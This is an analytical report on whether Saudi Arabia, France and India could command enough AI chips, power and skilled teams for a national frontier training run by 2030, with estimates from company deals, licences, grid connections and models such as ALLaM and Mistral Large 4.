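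In September 2026 people familiar with the matter said that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The money would go towards the 250 megawatts of data centres that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi company, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 250 megawatts would cost $9.5 billion. The $2.5 billion would cover about a quarter of that, which is enough for most of the buildings and power equipment if none of it is spent on chips.

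The full 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $72 billion, or 8% of the PIF's assets. The kingdom could raise that much if it put AI ahead of everything else, but much of the fund's wealth is in companies and property that it can't sell quickly. The search for investors suggests that the state can't or won't pay for the full plan alone.

Saudi Arabia could easily pay for one national cluster. In the cautious case, a 5e26 FLOP training run takes 145,000 H100-equivalents. At Hyperion's efficiency, these would draw 64 megawatts and cost about $2.5 billion, as much as Humain hopes to raise for its fund.

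The state is still lending to Humain, and in November 2026 its National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million of this is for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve a gigawatt. Servers and networks for 25 megawatts would cost over $600 million at the prices Epoch AI gives, so Humain has to find more than half of the money for them elsewhere.

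### The chip agreements

In May 2025, Humain planned to install up to 500 megawatts of AMD equipment and another 500 megawatts of Nvidia equipment over five years, according to SemiAnalysis. That November, it expanded the Nvidia plan to as many as 600,000 chips within three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. The table shows the status of the main agreements.

| Partner | Planned | Owner of the chips | Main user | Delivered? |
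|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for Humain's cloud | 35.1 megawatts by 2027 | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies | 1.1 megawatts by September 2026 |
| Nvidia, for an American customer | 50 megawatts in June 2027 | Not disclosed | The unnamed customer | No, final agreement pending |
| AMD, current chips | 13,000 chips in 2026 | Probably Humain | Humain's cloud customers | Partly |
| AMD and Cisco joint venture | Up to 250 megawatts from late 2027, 1 gigawatt by 2030 | The venture, which Humain leads | Luma AI for the first 100 megawatts | No |
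| Amazon | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028 | Probably Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | No |
| xAI | More than 500 megawatts | Not disclosed | xAI | Unconfirmed |

Nvidia's part has shrunk the most. The new 84 megawatts amount to about 27,000 chips, under 5% of the 600,000, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). About 6,000 are Blackwell chips, due to start being deployed in late 2026, and 21,000 are from the newer Rubin generation, for 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts were for an American customer.

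Humain seems to have announced some of the machines in the 84 megawatts before. Subtracting the American customer's 50 megawatts leaves 34, and adding the 1.1 already running gives 35.1, the same figure that *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reported seven weeks earlier.

Amazon's commitment also looks smaller than it did. HUMAIN (2025) announced that Amazon would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. In September 2026, Amazon promised up to 50 megawatts of capacity by 2028, Al Eqtisadiah reports. Using the Middle East Institute (2026) estimate of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that would support about 25,000 chips, a sixth of the earlier maximum, though Amazon could add more later.

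Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco is about a year late. AMD (2025) expected it to begin operating in 2026 with 100 megawatts of MI450 chips. Instead, the partners switched on a cluster of the older MI355X in August 2026, and AMD (2026) now expects the venture's next capacity in the second half of 2027. AMD and Cisco hold minority stakes, and Luma AI, an American company that makes video-generation models, agreed to buy all of the first 100 megawatts, according to *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain had led a $900 million investment round in Luma. Saudi money is therefore helping the venture's first customer pay for its capacity, which makes the contract weaker evidence of demand.

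The xAI site would matter most for frontier training. Humain announced it as a place to train future versions of Grok. It would start with about 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to some 45,000 H100s. But xAI has since become part of SpaceXAI, which has more computing power at a single site in Memphis than Saudi Arabia is likely to have in total by 2028. SpaceXAI has little need to train in Riyadh unless electricity or financing is better there.

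### American licences

On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42. Humain announced its plan for 600,000 chips the same day. The licensed chips would cost about $1 billion, according to an estimate in KFGO, and are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s.

The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it was still discussing with the two companies, and said it would monitor them continuously. It did not publish the requirements or a delivery schedule. The Middle East Institute urged it to publish both, because chips lose value while they wait for approval.

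Humain's orders probably already exceed this licence. The department's wording, "the equivalent of", suggests that other companies' chips count towards the limit. If an MI355X counts as 2.5 H100s, like a Blackwell, the 13,000 AMD chips equal 32,500 H100s and the 6,000 Blackwells another 15,000. At Hyperion's efficiency, the 20 megawatts of Rubin chips for Humain's cloud add 45,000, which takes the total past 88,000. The American customer's 50 megawatts would add more than 110,000. Unless Washington has granted unannounced licences, Humain and its customer will need new ones for 2027.

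G42 and other approved companies in the Emirates have not needed individual licences since July 2026, as Freifeld reported, but Saudi Arabia doesn't have that status. Hancock writes that G42's exemption runs only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure, and that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

Humain also wants to rent chips to customers abroad, a business the US government is watching more closely. In November 2026 the government issued rules against Chinese developers using American chips remotely through data centres in other countries, according to Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Humain is waiting for its next licence, so it will be careful about which customers it accepts.

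### DataVolt at Neom

Oxagon is the industrial city of Neom, the giant development on the Red Sea coast. In February 2025 the Saudi developer DataVolt agreed to build data centres there, with 1.5 gigawatts running by 2028 for about $5 billion. That budget was never realistic, because the buildings alone would cost $15 billion at the price of the Riyadh tender.

DataVolt and Humain have begun work on 100 megawatts of capacity, which they expect to have ready in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). This is part of a 360-megawatt phase. The whole campus was originally due to reach 1.5 gigawatts by 2028, but that is now its eventual size, so the partners expect a fifteenth of the original capacity by the original date. Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reports that DataVolt is trying to build faster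 and wants to sell the computing power abroad. It puts the cost at $1 billion, which is consistent with 100 megawatts without chips.

With 100 megawatts of Hyperion-class chips, the building would hold about 225,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 5e26 FLOP training run in a little over two months. But someone still has to buy the chips, which would cost about $2.5 billion, and the partners intend the building for domestic and foreign cloud customers.

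### Electricity, heat and missiles

Saudi Arabia uses roughly 400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 46 gigawatts. With cooling, 1.9 gigawatts of computing equipment would add 5–6% to average demand, which the country could supply from its abundant gas and sunlight. The full 6 gigawatts would add 16–20% and require many new power stations.

Connecting the sites to the grid may be harder than generating the power. Nexithon Technologies argues that the kingdom is short of timely grid connections, and that the November loans reflect an expectation that connections will become scarcer than chips. That may be right for the 2030s. For now, chips are the tighter limit, because Humain has borrowed to connect a gigawatt but to buy chips for only one-fortieth of that capacity.

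Heat raises the cost of running data centers in Saudi Arabia. The latest AI chips need liquid cooling (an MI355X can draw 1.4 kilowatts), and in a Riyadh summer the liquid must release its heat into air well above 40°C. Evaporating water would help, but Riyadh depends heavily on desalinated water pumped from the coast. Operators there will probably use closed loops and chillers, which save water but use more electricity. Cooling is easier at Oxagon because it is on the sea.

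Oxagon is also about twice as far from Iran as Riyadh is, but Iranian missiles can reach both, and missiles from Yemen have flown past Oxagon to Israel. Humain told Bloomberg in September that it was on schedule despite the war, in which Iranian attacks had damaged American data centres in neighbouring states. Its foreign partners may be less patient. Winston Ma of New York University warned in Al Eqtisadiah that without long commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's large projects could become high-tech property with no servers.

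Saudi Arabia's plans are already spread over several sites hundreds of kilometres apart. This gives some protection, but no single site is likely to be as large as Stargate UAE before 2030.

### Models and the people who made them

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, began ALLaM, the country's main family of language models. It made versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Arabic and English text. Of the 25 national model projects in CNAS's index that disclose a foreign or shared base, 14 use Llama.

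The authority also trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, on about 5.2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 2.2e23 FLOP, which about 65 H100s could do in 100 days. The Emirati model K2-V2 took more than 20 times as much compute as the Saudi model, and a 5e26 FLOP run would take about 2,300 times as much.

Humain took over ALLaM in 2025 and used a 34-billion-parameter version for its Arabic chatbot, Humain Chat. It is unclear how much of that model was trained from scratch. Even if all of it was, and we generously assume 10 trillion training tokens, the run would have used 2e24 FLOP, less than half the compute used for K2-V2. Humain later said it would use Nvidia's Nemotron open models to train the chatbot, so it doesn't seem to be moving towards large pretraining runs of its own.

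Few people in Saudi Arabia are likely to have experience with large training runs. Those who do are most likely to be at the data authority, Humain or King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, but none of the three is known to have trained a model the size of K2-V2. Humain can afford to hire from abroad, and running thousands of AMD and Nvidia chips will train operators. But keeping a cloud service available does not teach them how to choose a model's design or rescue a failing training run.

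### What the state could command

Humain's own chips do fairly well on the five tests, much as G42's do.

| Test | Humain's own chips | AMD and Cisco joint venture | Amazon's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Humain | The venture, with American minority owners | Probably Amazon |
| Operation | Humain, if its staff can work without suppliers' help | Probably Humain | Amazon |
| Reservation | Ministries and companies, which the state could displace | Luma AI for the first 100 megawatts | Amazon's customers |
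| Permission | Installed chips should keep running, but under American conditions | As for Humain, and its partners answer to Washington | Washington can give orders to Amazon |
| Endurance | Long enough for one run with good spares | Less certain without AMD and Cisco engineers | Poor without Amazon's staff |

By 2030 Humain should own about 94,000 H100-equivalents outright, if the AMD, Blackwell and Rubin orders for its cloud all arrive. The joint venture's next 250 megawatts would add 560,000, or about 340,000 without Luma's share. Amazon's 50 megawatts and the unnamed American customer's capacity would bring the country's total to about 900,000. This total excludes the new buildings at Oxagon and Riyadh because they may house the venture's chips, which would then be counted twice.

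| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run, 16-bit | 100-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's own | 94,000 | 3e26 FLOP | 6e26 FLOP |
| Humain's and the venture's, without Luma's share | 430,000 | 1.5e27 FLOP | 3e27 FLOP |
| All expected on Saudi soil by 2030 | 900,000 | 3e27 FLOP | 6e27 FLOP |
| The same with xAI's 500 megawatts | 2 million | 7e27 FLOP | 1.4e28 FLOP |
| Humain's full 2030 target | 4.3 million | 1.5e28 FLOP | 2.9e28 FLOP |

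The top row overstates Humain's training capacity. A third of those chips are AMD's, which use different software from Nvidia's, and few teams have run one large training job across both. The Nvidia chips alone would need about four months to complete 5e26 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic. Nearly half of the 94,000 are Rubin chips, which slow down more than older chips when a team has to use 16-bit arithmetic instead. The cloud was over 90% full in September, so the government would have to take the machines away from its own ministries.

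With the joint venture's chips, Saudi Arabia could comfortably do a run of that size and the experiments before it. No realistic total of Saudi chips could deliver 3e28 FLOP in 100 days. Even over nine months with 8-bit arithmetic, a 3e28 FLOP run would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents. To get that many, the state would have to take over xAI's site, which may never be built, and connect it to about half of the country's other chips.

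These numbers are close to those for G42 in the UAE, which will probably have 88,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. But Abu Dhabi expects about 2.5 million in total, most of them for OpenAI, while Saudi Arabia has no tenant of that size. Humain therefore owns or leads a larger share of a much smaller total, and Riyadh has less bargaining power. Emirati teams have also pretrained much larger models than Saudi teams. If both countries received 145,000 H100-equivalents tomorrow, an Emirati team would probably be ready to use them a year or more before a Saudi one.

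Humain's search for outside investment could also reduce the state's control. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain and G42 were seeking outside capital, and possibly American majority owners, to keep their access to American chips. If Humain took an American majority owner, it would get more chips, but the chips it now owns for the state would belong to an American-controlled company.

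## France and the European programmes it draws on

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, regularly trains large language models from scratch and now has its own chips to do it. Neither Gulf state can match this, although Mistral is still small compared with the leading American AI companies. The French government has also won pledges for some of Europe's largest data centres, but most of the pledged money is foreign, and by December 2026 few of the sites had got beyond planning.

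### The 109 billion euros

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The money was to come from the private sector, according to Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies. Three foreign pledges made up €60–80 billion of it, or 55–73%. The largest, €30–50 billion according to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale, was for a campus backed by the Emirati fund MGX. The Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion, and Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, promised €10 billion.

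The headline figure doesn't separate chips from buildings, but the price per gigawatt is a good indication of what a pledge covers. At Epoch AI's prices, a pledge that covers everything should cost around €33 billion per gigawatt, and one that covers only the building and its power supply about €11 billion. The table includes some pledges from 2026.

| Pledge | Amount | Power | Price per gigawatt |
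|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack, Le Bosquel (2025) | €10 billion | 1 gigawatt | €10 billion |
| Campus IA, Fouju (2025) | €50 billion | 1.4 gigawatts | €36 billion |
| SoftBank, first phase (2026) | €45 billion | 3.1 gigawatts | €15 billion |
| Nebius, Béthune (2026) | €8 billion | 240 megawatts | €33 billion |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region (2026) | €5 billion | 500 megawatts | €10 billion |

Only the Fouju and Béthune budgets look large enough to include the chips. Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025), the developer's public consultation file, confirms that the €50 billion Fouju budget covers servers and chips as well as buildings. Chips accounted for perhaps €20–33 billion of the €109 billion if Fouju was the only one of the three big 2025 pledges to include them. This estimate is rough because Brookfield's share could also include some chips.

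According to Observatoire des multinationales, the business newspaper La Tribune reported that nearly €90 billion of the total was secure after ten months. Three months later Fluidstack pulled out. The government's own count is more modest. In January 2026 developers were looking for 28.6 gigawatts and had secured 5.8, meaning that they had a site and a commitment to connect it, according to Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). By June, 11 of the 13 companies that had made pledges at the 2025 events had at least one site, according to Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026), the press kit for the government's annual investment summit. The press kit gives the secured power as 6 gigawatts in two places, which fits the ministry's figure, but as 15 in another.

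None of these figures measures computers in operation. The clearest result so far is Mistral's data centre south of Paris, whose 44-megawatt capacity is less than 1% of the secured power.

### The largest sites

| Site | Power | Developer | Known tenant | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, near Paris | 240 megawatts, later 700, eventually 1,400 | Campus IA | Mistral, up to 200 megawatts | First three data centres in early 2028 |
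| Le Bosquel | 1 gigawatt | SoftBank and Sesterce | – | By 2031 |
| Dunkirk | About 1.7 gigawatts | SoftBank | – | By 2031 |
| Bouchain | 400 megawatts | SoftBank | – | By 2031 |
| Escaudain | 700 megawatts at first | Brookfield's company Data4 | – | – |
| Béthune | 240 megawatts | Nebius | Nebius's cloud customers | Full capacity in 2027 |
| Paris region | 250 megawatts, later 500 | Verne and Ardian | – | First half around 2030 |
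| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 megawatts | Mistral | Mistral and its customers | Running |

The Dunkirk figure is what remains of SoftBank's 3.1 gigawatts after subtracting its other two sites. Brookfield also plans a large site at Cambrai.

Fouju is the most advanced of the very large projects. Mistral, Nvidia, MGX and the French public investment bank Bpifrance formed a joint venture for it in May 2025 (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). The developers got their environmental permits in July 2026 and their building permit on 28 August, although the government had said in June that the campus was already under construction. According to the local authority's timetable, work began in September, while archaeologists were still digging on 15 hectares of the site (Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, *Calendrier du projet Campus IA*, 2026). The construction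 group Eiffage has a contract worth more than €120 million for shared infrastructure, including a substation that could eventually supply 1.4 gigawatts (Clemessy, *Campus AI*, 2026).

The joint venture will be more like a landlord than a cloud company. It will buy the land and build the roads, grid connection and fibre links. Data-centre operators and users will then move in and pay for energy, security and maintenance. The chips will therefore probably belong to them, and the French state's stake through Bpifrance won't give it administrator access. A framework agreement between France and the Emirates guarantees that the campus will include a "sovereign cloud", but Campus IA explains this only as data stored in France, a definition that a cloud run by an American company could meet.

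Mistral's reservation could fill the entire first phase, which will have 160–200 megawatts for computing equipment after normal overheads are subtracted from its 240-megawatt grid supply. Later phases have no announced tenant. The partners are also choosing a second French site and want up to 3 gigawatts in all, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

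Pledged projects can fall through, as one did at Le Bosquel in northern France. Fluidstack signed a memorandum with the government in February 2025 to build one of the world's largest AI supercomputers there. In March 2026 it dropped the plan, along with a second project linked to Mistral, after winning larger contracts in the United States (The Energy Mag, *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion*, 2026). The authorities reopened the bidding, and in June a joint venture between SoftBank, the majority owner, and the French cloud company Sesterce announced that it had won the site (StorageNewsletter, *Choose France Summit 2026*, 2026).

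SoftBank has promised up to €75 billion for 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity across France, starting with €45 billion in the north by 2031 (Euronews, 2026). *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) classes the €45 billion as firm and most of the summit's other pledges as conditional. "Firm" seems generous, because at Bouchain SoftBank is only the preferred bidder for a lease from EDF, the state-owned electricity company.

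### Electricity and the grid

Few countries could power a frontier training run as easily as France. Nuclear reactors generated about 360 terawatt-hours in 2024, two thirds of the country's electricity, and France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average surplus of 10 gigawatts. A 3e28 FLOP run in the cautious case would need about 4 gigawatts of IT power at the efficiency of Meta's Hyperion site, or 5 to 6 with cooling. The surplus is smaller on cold winter evenings, because many French homes have electric heating, but a data centre could reduce its load for a few hours without losing much of a 100-day run.

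The harder part is getting that power to a particular site. The government and the grid operator RTE have a "fast track" that cuts the wait to three or four years for very large users at favourable locations. The first five sites are Fouju, Le Bosquel, Dunkirk, Escaudain and Montereau, with 3.8 gigawatts of initial capacity between them. RTE signed the first fast-track contract, for Fouju, in January 2026 (RTE, 2026). The contract provides for 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029, and capacity could rise to 1,400 later.

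A developer that signs a contract at the end of 2026 and waits three or four years will get its power between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030, too late for a training run that has to finish by 2030. Fouju's second step could also come too late if RTE takes all the time it has allowed itself. Before 2030, France's surplus therefore matters less than the few sites whose connections are already under way, though it could be an advantage in the early 2030s.

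Ambitions for France were once larger. A policy paper by Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, set a minimum of 5–6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2028. By its calculation, France would have needed 20 gigawatts by 2030, for €250–300 billion, to match its weight in the world economy. That budget works out to €12.5–15 billion per gigawatt, which would have been too little to cover most of the chips.

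### Mistral's data centres and backers

Mistral used to rent all its large machines. In April 2025, it decided to build its own cloud. It received its first Nvidia GB200 racks that July and took on its first outside customers in March 2026, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Its main site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, is for training. A smaller, 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis is for inference and was due to be fully running by the autumn (w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026)). This is probably the 10-megawatt cluster that *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026) places in a building belonging to the American company Digital Realty.

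The number of chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel is uncertain. ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026) gives 18,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. The site's 44 megawatts of power supports a similar estimate. At the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site, that would run about 53,000 H100-equivalents, or 35,000 to 44,000 if the 44 megawatts includes cooling.

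With 45,000 chips, Mistral could repeat the largest run of 2025 in a little over five months using 8-bit arithmetic, or in nearly eleven using 16-bit. It would have to stop nearly all its other work, including the experiments needed to prepare for such a run. Still, no other company covered so far comes as close to being able to do this with chips it owns and has already installed.

Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, some of it in Sweden. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* puts Mistral's current programme at €4 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for only about 120 megawatts, and the full gigawatt would cost around €33 billion.

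To raise more money, Mistral has begun to sell computing capacity before building it. ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM have signed multi-year commitments, which they can later exchange for computing time. The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* says of the planned gigawatt that "almost none of it exists yet". This is a sensible way to finance data centres, because lenders like guaranteed customers, but it also means that Mistral will have promised much of the new capacity to customers before the first chip arrives.

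One of the customers is Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to use Mistral's European chips for its own cloud and AI services, according to cloudmagazin (2026). In return, Microsoft will offer Mistral's models across its products, including versions for customers who run them fully disconnected from the internet (Microsoft and Mistral (2026)). The contract would not give Microsoft control of the machines, but in a crisis the French government would have to displace an American company from a French data centre.

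Mistral has both European and American shareholders. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, put €1.3 billion into Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025 and took about 11% of the company. Nvidia and several American venture funds also own shares. Seven global banks financed the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. Minority shareholders and banks can't switch off the data centre's computers. The French government can veto foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies such as AI, which makes a sale like DeepMind's to Google less likely, though a veto would be of little use if Mistral ran out of money.

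### How far Mistral's models trail

Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025. The model has 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Mistral trained it on about 3,000 H200 chips (The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*).

Training Large 3 on 20 trillion tokens, a plausible but assumed number, would take roughly 6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion operations, or about 5e24 FLOP. The 3,000 chips could do that in seven weeks with 16-bit arithmetic. If Mistral used them for 100 days instead, the total would be 1e25. By these estimates, the largest run of 2025 was 50 to 100 times bigger, and Large 3 may have taken no more compute than the Emirati university model K2-V2.

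Its successor, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters. Mistral released the weights in October 2026, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with a million-token context window. If 6% of its parameters are active, as in its predecessor, and Mistral trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the training run took about 1.1e25 FLOP. Even if Mistral had used all of its 45,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, the total would have been 3e26 FLOP, below the smallest benchmark.

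The independent tester Artificial Analysis scores Large 4 at 26 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests (Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026. Meta's Muse Ember, a low-cost model, scored 36. Mistral has strengths the index may miss, such as fluency in more than 160 languages, but it is far behind in general ability.

Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 31.7 for general tasks, but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, according to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*. Reinforcement learning has helped the leading models most in coding and science, so Mistral may have done less of it, or done it less well.

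More chips for the final run would only partly solve this. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, and Mistral could now do a run of that size in about two months. But Anthropic had perhaps 25 times as many chips for work other than the final run, and its staff had already trained several leading models. Mistral seems realistic about the gap. In August 2026 it began offering other companies' open-weight models on its platform, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026)).

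Mistral is the strongest candidate so far to run a French national project. Its engineers have designed, trained and released several generations of models, and they are now learning to operate a cluster 15 times the size of the one it used to train Mistral Large 3. A team with that experience could probably use new chips as soon as they arrived.

### Public supercomputers and the EU's gigafactories

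The French state already controls some computers directly, but they are small. Jean Zay, the main public machine for AI research, gained 1,456 H100s in an upgrade that began in 2024. These chips could perform about 5e24 FLOP in 100 days, enough to repeat Large 3's training run if the low end of the estimate for its compute is correct.

France is building a much larger machine, Alice Recoque, with European money. It was due to arrive in 2026, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Germany's Jupiter, a supercomputer of the same class, has 24,000 chips. If Alice Recoque has about as much computing power for AI as Jupiter, it could complete a training run of 8e25 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.7e26 with 8-bit arithmetic. Scientists will use both French machines for many other purposes. The government could displace these scientists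 in an emergency, but it would have to share decisions about Alice Recoque with its European partners.

The EU's "gigafactories" are meant to be several times larger. At the Paris summit in 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money, including €20 billion for these sites. According to the OECD article, five of them would have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That date is no longer possible, because the Commission opened its tender, now for up to seven sites, only in July 2026, and the winners still have to raise money, build the sites and install the chips. Even for sites well below a gigawatt, 2029 looks more realistic.

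A hundred thousand Blackwell chips have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s. A site of that size could do 9e26 FLOP in 100 days, comfortably more than the largest training run of 2025. It would cost roughly €4–7 billion, depending on how efficient the chips are, so €20 billion would pay for three to five sites. Seven sites would need more private money, and private investors will want paying customers.

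Together, seven such sites would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents. In the best case, that is just enough for a 3e28 FLOP run lasting nine months. The OECD article argues for this kind of pooling and cites work by GENCI, France's national computing agency, and the University of Bristol on training a model across separate centres. But the sites would be in different countries, perhaps with different chips and without fast enough links between them. All the governments and investors would also have to agree to stop other work at the sites for nine months.

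It is unclear who would decide how to use a gigafactory in a crisis. If France hosted one, French police could enter the building and French law would bind its staff. But the EU, other member states and private companies would have paid for much of the machine and would expect their share of it. A dispute with Washington might unite France and its partners, since the American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 alarmed governments across Europe, but a purely French emergency would not. The question is best settled before the Commission signs the contracts, while the host government can still ask for the right to use the whole machine under defined conditions.

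### What the state could command

Mistral's fleet does better on the five tests than any other large group of chips expected in France.

| Test | Mistral's own French sites | Other tenants at Fouju | A gigafactory in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mistral, with foreign minority shareholders | Each tenant or its data-centre operator | A public-private group |
| Operation | Mistral's staff, with some American software | Each tenant's operator | The winning group, probably European |
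| Reservation | Mistral, European companies and Microsoft | Not known | Researchers and companies from several countries |
| Permission | Installed chips should keep running | Washington could give orders to any American tenant | Installed chips should keep running |
| Endurance | Long enough for one run with good spares | Poor if the operator is foreign | Probably long enough for one run |

Software is the weakest point. VAST Data, a New York company, supplies the system that stores and moves data in Mistral's clusters (VAST Data, 2026), and Nvidia's software runs the chips. Both should keep working if support ends, provided Mistral has full local copies and licences that don't require contact with a server abroad. The engineers who built the clusters could probably replace the storage system in weeks.

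France also starts from a better position with Washington than the Gulf states. It was one of the eighteen close allies that the Biden administration's chip rule would have left almost unrestricted, and its orders haven't depended on individual licences with security conditions. But Mistral's plans for 2027 rely on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which a new US rule could still block.

Mistral is a private company, so the government would need its cooperation or a legal order. A 2023 law allows ministers to requisition people, goods and services when there is a serious threat to the nation. For a willing national champion like Mistral, such an order would mostly be a formality that releases it from its contracts with other customers. French orders don't apply at the Swedish site.

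The foreign-backed campuses would mostly not count. SoftBank, Brookfield and Nebius can fill their sites with foreign tenants' chips, and a government that seized them would lack the passwords and staff to run them. The buildings could still be useful. SoftBank's budget seems to leave out most of the chips, so the company will look for tenants who bring their own. Mistral or the state could rent space there and install French-owned machines, which would save the years it takes to connect a new site.

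By 2030, France could have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, including those at Mistral's present sites. This assumes that Fouju's first phase, Nebius's site and the first half of the Verne campus all open on time with chips as efficient as Hyperion's. Fouju's second grid connection would raise the total to 2.1 million if tenants used its full capacity immediately. SoftBank's 3.1 gigawatts could add about 5 million more, but probably after 2030.

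| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run, 16-bit | 100-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's main site today | 45,000 | 1.6e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP |
| Mistral's, with 200 megawatts at Fouju | 500,000 | 1.7e27 FLOP | 3.5e27 FLOP |
| All expected on French soil by 2030 | 1.3 million | 4.5e27 FLOP | 9e27 FLOP |
| The same with Fouju's second connection | 2.1 million | 7e27 FLOP | 1.5e28 FLOP |
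| The same with SoftBank's first phase | 7.3 million | 2.5e28 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |

The second row is the best estimate of compute under national control, assuming Mistral uses its whole reservation at Fouju and owns the chips there. That would be enough to complete a 5e26 FLOP run in about a month and carry out the experiments during the rest of the year. The chips would cost roughly €4–5 billion, so Mistral would have to raise far more than it has so far, or the state would have to pay. Otherwise, France would have its current 45,000 H100-equivalents and a few thousand more at Les Ulis, and the same run would be a risky one that used all of them for five months.

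A run of 3e28 FLOP would take 1.6 million H100-equivalents even in the best case. France could reach that number in only two ways. It could take over most of the foreign-owned chips on its soil, or Mistral could build its full gigawatt by early 2030, mostly in France, and use all of it to train one model for nine months. The second way is legally simple and needs no confrontation with the United States, but it needs about €33 billion and grid connections that developers should already have started to arrange.

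## India

India's government has taken a cheaper approach than the Gulf states or France. It pays private companies for time on their AI chips and offers it to researchers and startups at a discount. Indian teams have used this subsidised time to train several language models from scratch, but the largest took only about a seven-hundredth of the compute of the biggest training run of 2025. The state owns almost none of the chips, and American companies will be the main users of some of the much larger data centres now planned.

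### Renting chips by the hour

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹104 billion, about $1.1 billion, over five years. Compute subsidies account for more than 40% of the budget, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution that Sahdev cites in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Those subsidies come to about $450 million, while a cluster for a 5e26 FLOP run in the cautious case would cost about $2.5 billion.

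The mission spends this money on chip time. Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the bidders the government approves must buy and run the chips themselves. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists 14 successful bidders, including Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta. Researchers and startups apply for hours through a government portal. The lowest bids averaged ₹115 an hour, and users pay about ₹65, or 70 cents.

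Even at that price, it is hard to find enough users for the chips. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had granted 237 projects 9.3 million chip-hours, which the whole pool could deliver in about ten days. That figure must leave out the biggest model projects, because siliconindia reports that the voice company Gnani.ai alone received 13 million hours. Still, a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government has agreed to let the companies sell chip time to customers anywhere in the world.

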